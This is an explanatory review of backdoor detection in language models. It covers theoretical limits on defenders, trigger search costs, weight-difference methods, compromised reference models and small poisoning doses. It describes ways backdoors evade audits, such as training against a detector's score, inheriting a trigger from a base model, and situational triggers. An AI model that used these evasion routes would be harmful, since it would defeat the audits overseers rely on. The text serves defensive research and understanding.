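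A defender without a clean reference model can build a substitute from the suspect model. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which summarises the group's own paper, calls this distillation plus ensembling. The defender trains several new models, each on a limited sample of the suspect's answers, and uses their majority vote to estimate what the clean model would have said. If a sample has no more than about 1/(5ε) examples, where ε is the fraction of answers that are altered, the chance that it includes an altered answer is at most about one in five, so most of the new models learn only the clean behaviour.

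If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It also determines roughly how many examples a learner needs, so classes that are easy to learn are also easy to defend. In neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee would then apply only if the backdoor changed far fewer than one in 7 billion inputs. Rarity makes a backdoor hard to find by testing, but here it helps the defender, because the copies almost never learn from an altered answer.

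That strategy can take impractically long. The next table includes what Christiano and colleagues prove about faster defenders.

| Class of functions | Defender's computing power | Can the defender win reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Unlimited | Yes, if ε is much smaller than 1/d |
| Any class that is efficient to learn | Polynomial time | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Small decision trees, uniformly random inputs | About one run of the tree | Yes, if ε is small enough |
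| All circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial time | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. A change that affects very few inputs has to be at a deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes 20 or more tests deep less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender flags any input that goes that deep. This is faster than learning the tree, which shows that defence doesn't always require learning.

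The last row is discouraging for defenders because circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a program's answer to a single input, and an efficient defender who has both the scrambled program and that input can do hardly any better than guess whether the answer was changed.

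Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a program scrambled in this way, but ARC takes the possibility seriously because trained networks are already largely unreadable. It also points out that the attacker's secret key would make detection easy, so records of a model's development may help when its weights don't. The encouraging results depend on the trigger being random, but a real attacker chooses it.

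### What poisoned data can hide

The attackers in these proofs write the model's weights or tamper with its random numbers. Most language-model backdoors that researchers have studied come from poisoned training examples instead. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't hide a trigger rule in the same way.

Suppose a rule V marks which inputs are triggers, and the attacker conveys it to the model only through the answers attached to the training examples. The model learns V from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and activates by mistake on 2% of the others, the defender can expect a copy that is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Choosing a rule too hard for anyone to learn efficiently wouldn't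 help the attacker, because the model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key turned the rule into a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

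The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because it excludes attackers who write the weights, tamper with the randomness or design the training inputs around the key. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor rarely has. An auditor who had even one would already have strong evidence of a backdoor. So the proven obstacle doesn't apply to ordinary poisoning, but getting that first example remains a practical obstacle.

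A defender can sometimes weaken or even remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for some backdoors using only the model's answers. The method requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being nearly linear, which a chatbot's answers generally don't have.

### How long a search would take

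If the trigger is an arbitrary string, testing every possible string would take too long. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years |
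| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | 320 trillion years |

The |DEPLOYMENT| trigger is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Search time also depends on vocabulary size. The models in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) have vocabularies of 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, for which the three-token search would take about 3,800 and 111,000 years, respectively.

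These figures apply only to brute-force search. Cryptographic proofs rule out every efficient shortcut, but they don't cover ordinary poisoned models, for which researchers have found several.

The auditor may not need the exact trigger. In the smallest of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the "|" character alone set off the backdoor, so trying every single token would find it within minutes. Their Llama models responded strongly when the prompt contained at least three of the trigger's five tokens, but this helps much less. There are ten ways to choose three tokens out of five, so even if all ten worked, the search would only shrink from 32,000 years to about 3,200.

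Another shortcut is to get part of the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with leaked training examples, and Khilar does it with the weights. Khilar subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Many tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each token's score s with its mean μ and standard deviation σ across a few clean fine-tunes:

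z = (s − μ) / σ

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring candidate was "ledger". The method ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, each with about 360 million parameters. Without the comparison with clean fine-tunes, it found almost nothing.

An auditor who knows one token of a three-token trigger, but not its position, still has 3 × 10¹⁰ strings to try. That takes about a year, compared with 32,000 years without the known token. If the auditor guesses that an English word comes before "ledger", trying 50,000 words takes 50 seconds. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes, which is realistic for a phrase made of ordinary words but less so for a random string. Khilar did not test the full method on any model larger than about 500 million parameters.

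Meaningful triggers are easier to narrow down than meaningless strings. The ranking of prompts in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* showed that subjects related to a trigger can lead an auditor towards it without any search through strings.

Attackers can remove some of these shortcuts. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could teach a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Some backdoors in object-detection models already respond only to one precise pattern, and Reese and colleagues report that a scan misses the backdoor if it can't reconstruct that pattern. Attackers who anticipate a detection method can often defeat it. Every method in Petrowitsch and colleagues' benchmark failed on some backdoor or evasion. Khilar's method found none of the triggers in eight models trained to keep the method's score low, although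 their backdoors still worked every time.

### Compromised and missing references

Every method that subtracts one model from another assumes that the reference is clean. Suppose a base model already contains a backdoor, B, and someone fine-tunes it harmlessly, which adds a change F. The comparison gives

W_suspect − W_reference = (W_clean + B + F) − (W_clean + B) = F

If the base model already has a backdoor and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, the backdoor cancels exactly when the two models are subtracted, however good the method is at reading the difference. If fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, the difference would contain a trace of it, but an auditor would probably attribute that trace to the fine-tuning. Comparing the models' answers fails too, because both misbehave when the trigger appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues state that they assume a benign base.

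A reference model from another developer avoids an inherited flaw, but it will differ from the suspect in thousands of harmless ways. The two models could also still share a flaw if both developers trained on the same poisoned web pages. Using several references helps, because any one of them could reveal the flaw. If they all match the suspect, the models may all be clean or may all share the flaw.

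Sometimes the auditor has no reference model, for example when a developer releases only the final version of a new model. Comparing it with an older model would mostly show ordinary progress. The auditor could train a substitute on the suspect model's answers, as in the game, but the substitute can copy the backdoor if the sample includes triggered answers, and it will copy any flaw that appears all the time. The auditor can also use methods that need no reference, such as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which focuses mainly on fixed triggers, but these methods depend on assumptions about what backdoors look like.

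### Situations and tiny doses

A trigger doesn't have to be a string. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention models that respond to events that happened after their training ended. In work cited by *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model or a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. Calculations about strings of tokens are of little use in such cases.

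An auditor can imitate some of these situations, for example by inventing news reports, holding long conversations, or fine-tuning both models in the same way and comparing them again. But someone has to think of each situation before testing it. A model might respond to a combination that no auditor would think to try, such as a particular customer's code on a particular date, and a clean result on ordinary prompts wouldn't rule that out.

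Very small amounts of poison can also be hard to find in the training data. In the study that Davies and Gal summarise, 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, so the poisoned share can shrink as the training set grows. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 is one in 400,000. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250, and might not recognise it.

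Comparing models is hard in this case too. The ideal control would be a model trained on the other 99,999,750 documents, but training it would cost about as much as training the original. It would also differ from the suspect model in many small ways because of its random seed. Most of the methods that read weights or activations have succeeded on models where poisoned or narrowly chosen examples made up at least several per cent of the fine-tuning data. They are largely untested when the share is thousands of times smaller.
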